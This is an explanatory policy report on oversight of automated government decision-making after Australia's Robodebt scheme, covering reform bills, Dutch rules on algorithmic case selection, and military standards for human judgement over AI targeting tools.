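The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations on automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It also said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, that departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. In its November 2023 response, the government accepted both recommendations and said it was committed to developing a comprehensive framework.

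Progress since then has been slow. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September, more than three years after the Royal Commission's report, a spokesperson said consultations were continuing.

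That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. It would require agencies to assess risks before they automate, tell people when they have done so, and let staff override high-risk decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliament-tracking site, records a second reading on 7 September, the day the bill was introduced. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill, and that at least 23 agencies automate decisions but only four disclose it on their websites.

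Kate Chaney MP's main example in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) is aged care funding. She says that for most of a year an algorithm decided the funding and staff could not override it. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed changes only to results that were "clearly incorrect". Chaney is arguing for her own bill, but if her account is right, Australia had again built a welfare system in which officials could not correct mistakes they saw.

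The government has done more about outside investigation. It drafted a bill to give the Ombudsman access to agencies' computer systems and require public servants to assist, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. Agencies could withhold access if it posed an unacceptable security risk, an exception that could cover almost everything in a defence ministry.

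In the Netherlands, the dispute was about whether automated selection tools fall under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which, with some exceptions, forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The State Advocate thought selecting a case could probably count as such a decision. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that it does not automatically count as one, and that an agency needs no special law to select cases this way, as long as any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The agency must also investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, check for it regularly afterwards, prevent selection from having other serious effects, and tell those concerned that it selects cases this way.

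In 2025, Drouen and colleagues examined whether public agencies met these conditions. They sent a questionnaire to 86 agencies, got 36 complete replies and held group discussions with eleven, so their findings are only indicative. From the agencies' descriptions, the ban in Article 22 did not seem to apply to their tools, but the researchers did not examine the tools in use. In general, the agencies had not explicitly considered discrimination when they developed and managed their tools, and some were still working out which tools they had. Nearly all took human intervention for granted. One interviewee admitted that it can consist of initialling a file, in which case the official still does what the computer decided. Many agencies said that selection did not affect how officials treated a case. The researchers did not test this, and the Benefits department's own comparison of files could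 not establish it.

One agency had stopped giving its staff a fixed list of steps and let them decide what to do next. Others pointed out that if officials have no discretion, automating their work can be fairer and cause fewer mistakes. That is a sensible objection to requiring a human in every process, and it would apply to a targeting officer whose only task is to confirm that a voice is male.

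Public registers of algorithms have helped only a little. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, asked eight people from a Dutch municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to map a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The group identified dangers that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals and people's inability to contest them.

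### Military policy on human judgement

Defence is largely outside these reforms. Australia's first policy on AI in government exempted defence and national intelligence agencies, according to Brookes's *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. In a letter published in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch defence ministry reported that it knew of no algorithms in the EU's high-risk category. This gives limited reassurance, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

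Armed forces have rules of their own. The Cove's article compares several of them.

| | Document | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO | Principles of Responsible Use (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
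| Australia | Defence AI policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls |

The word "appropriate" usefully lets commanders vary their checks, since a missile about to hit a ship and a planned raid on a house need different ones. But it does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on a file or what evidence to look at. The Dutch data protection authority's word "meaningful" has the same weakness, although Dutch citizens can at least ask a court to decide what it means.

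The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) also has a gap. It does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it seems not to cover software that recommends targets but cannot fire, even if someone fires on the recommendation minutes later.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to revise the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days to revise it and was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego quoted that phrase and warned against weakening tests and human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

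In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the old standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would close part of the gap because it also covers AI used to plan attacks. But it does not explain what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

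In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) recommends that states consider separate talks on decision-support systems and draw on what they have learned about human oversight from the autonomous weapons debate.

In June 2026 the Dutch junior defence minister told parliament in a letter that AI decision-support systems were an operational necessity (Ministerie van Defensie, *Tweesporenbeleid 'AI-Decision Support System'*, 2026). The ministry will keep using software from the American company Palantir until a European system is ready, which it expects in mid-2028. The letter lists three safeguards for that period: only screened Palantir employees with Dutch nationality may access the network, all data stay in the Netherlands under Dutch control, and Palantir's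 staff take no part in operations. These safeguards protect the country from its supplier, but none concerns the time, evidence or authority of the officer who approves a target, although the country's recent experience of officials who processed flagged files might have led it to write more detailed rules for military reviewers.

Australian commanders may face the problem with an ally's software. The Cove's article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target from a partner country's system, while the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander has never met the analysts who built the file and asks whether to apply the partner's standard or Australia's. Australia has published no procedure for this, so the article urges units to write and test their own before they deploy.
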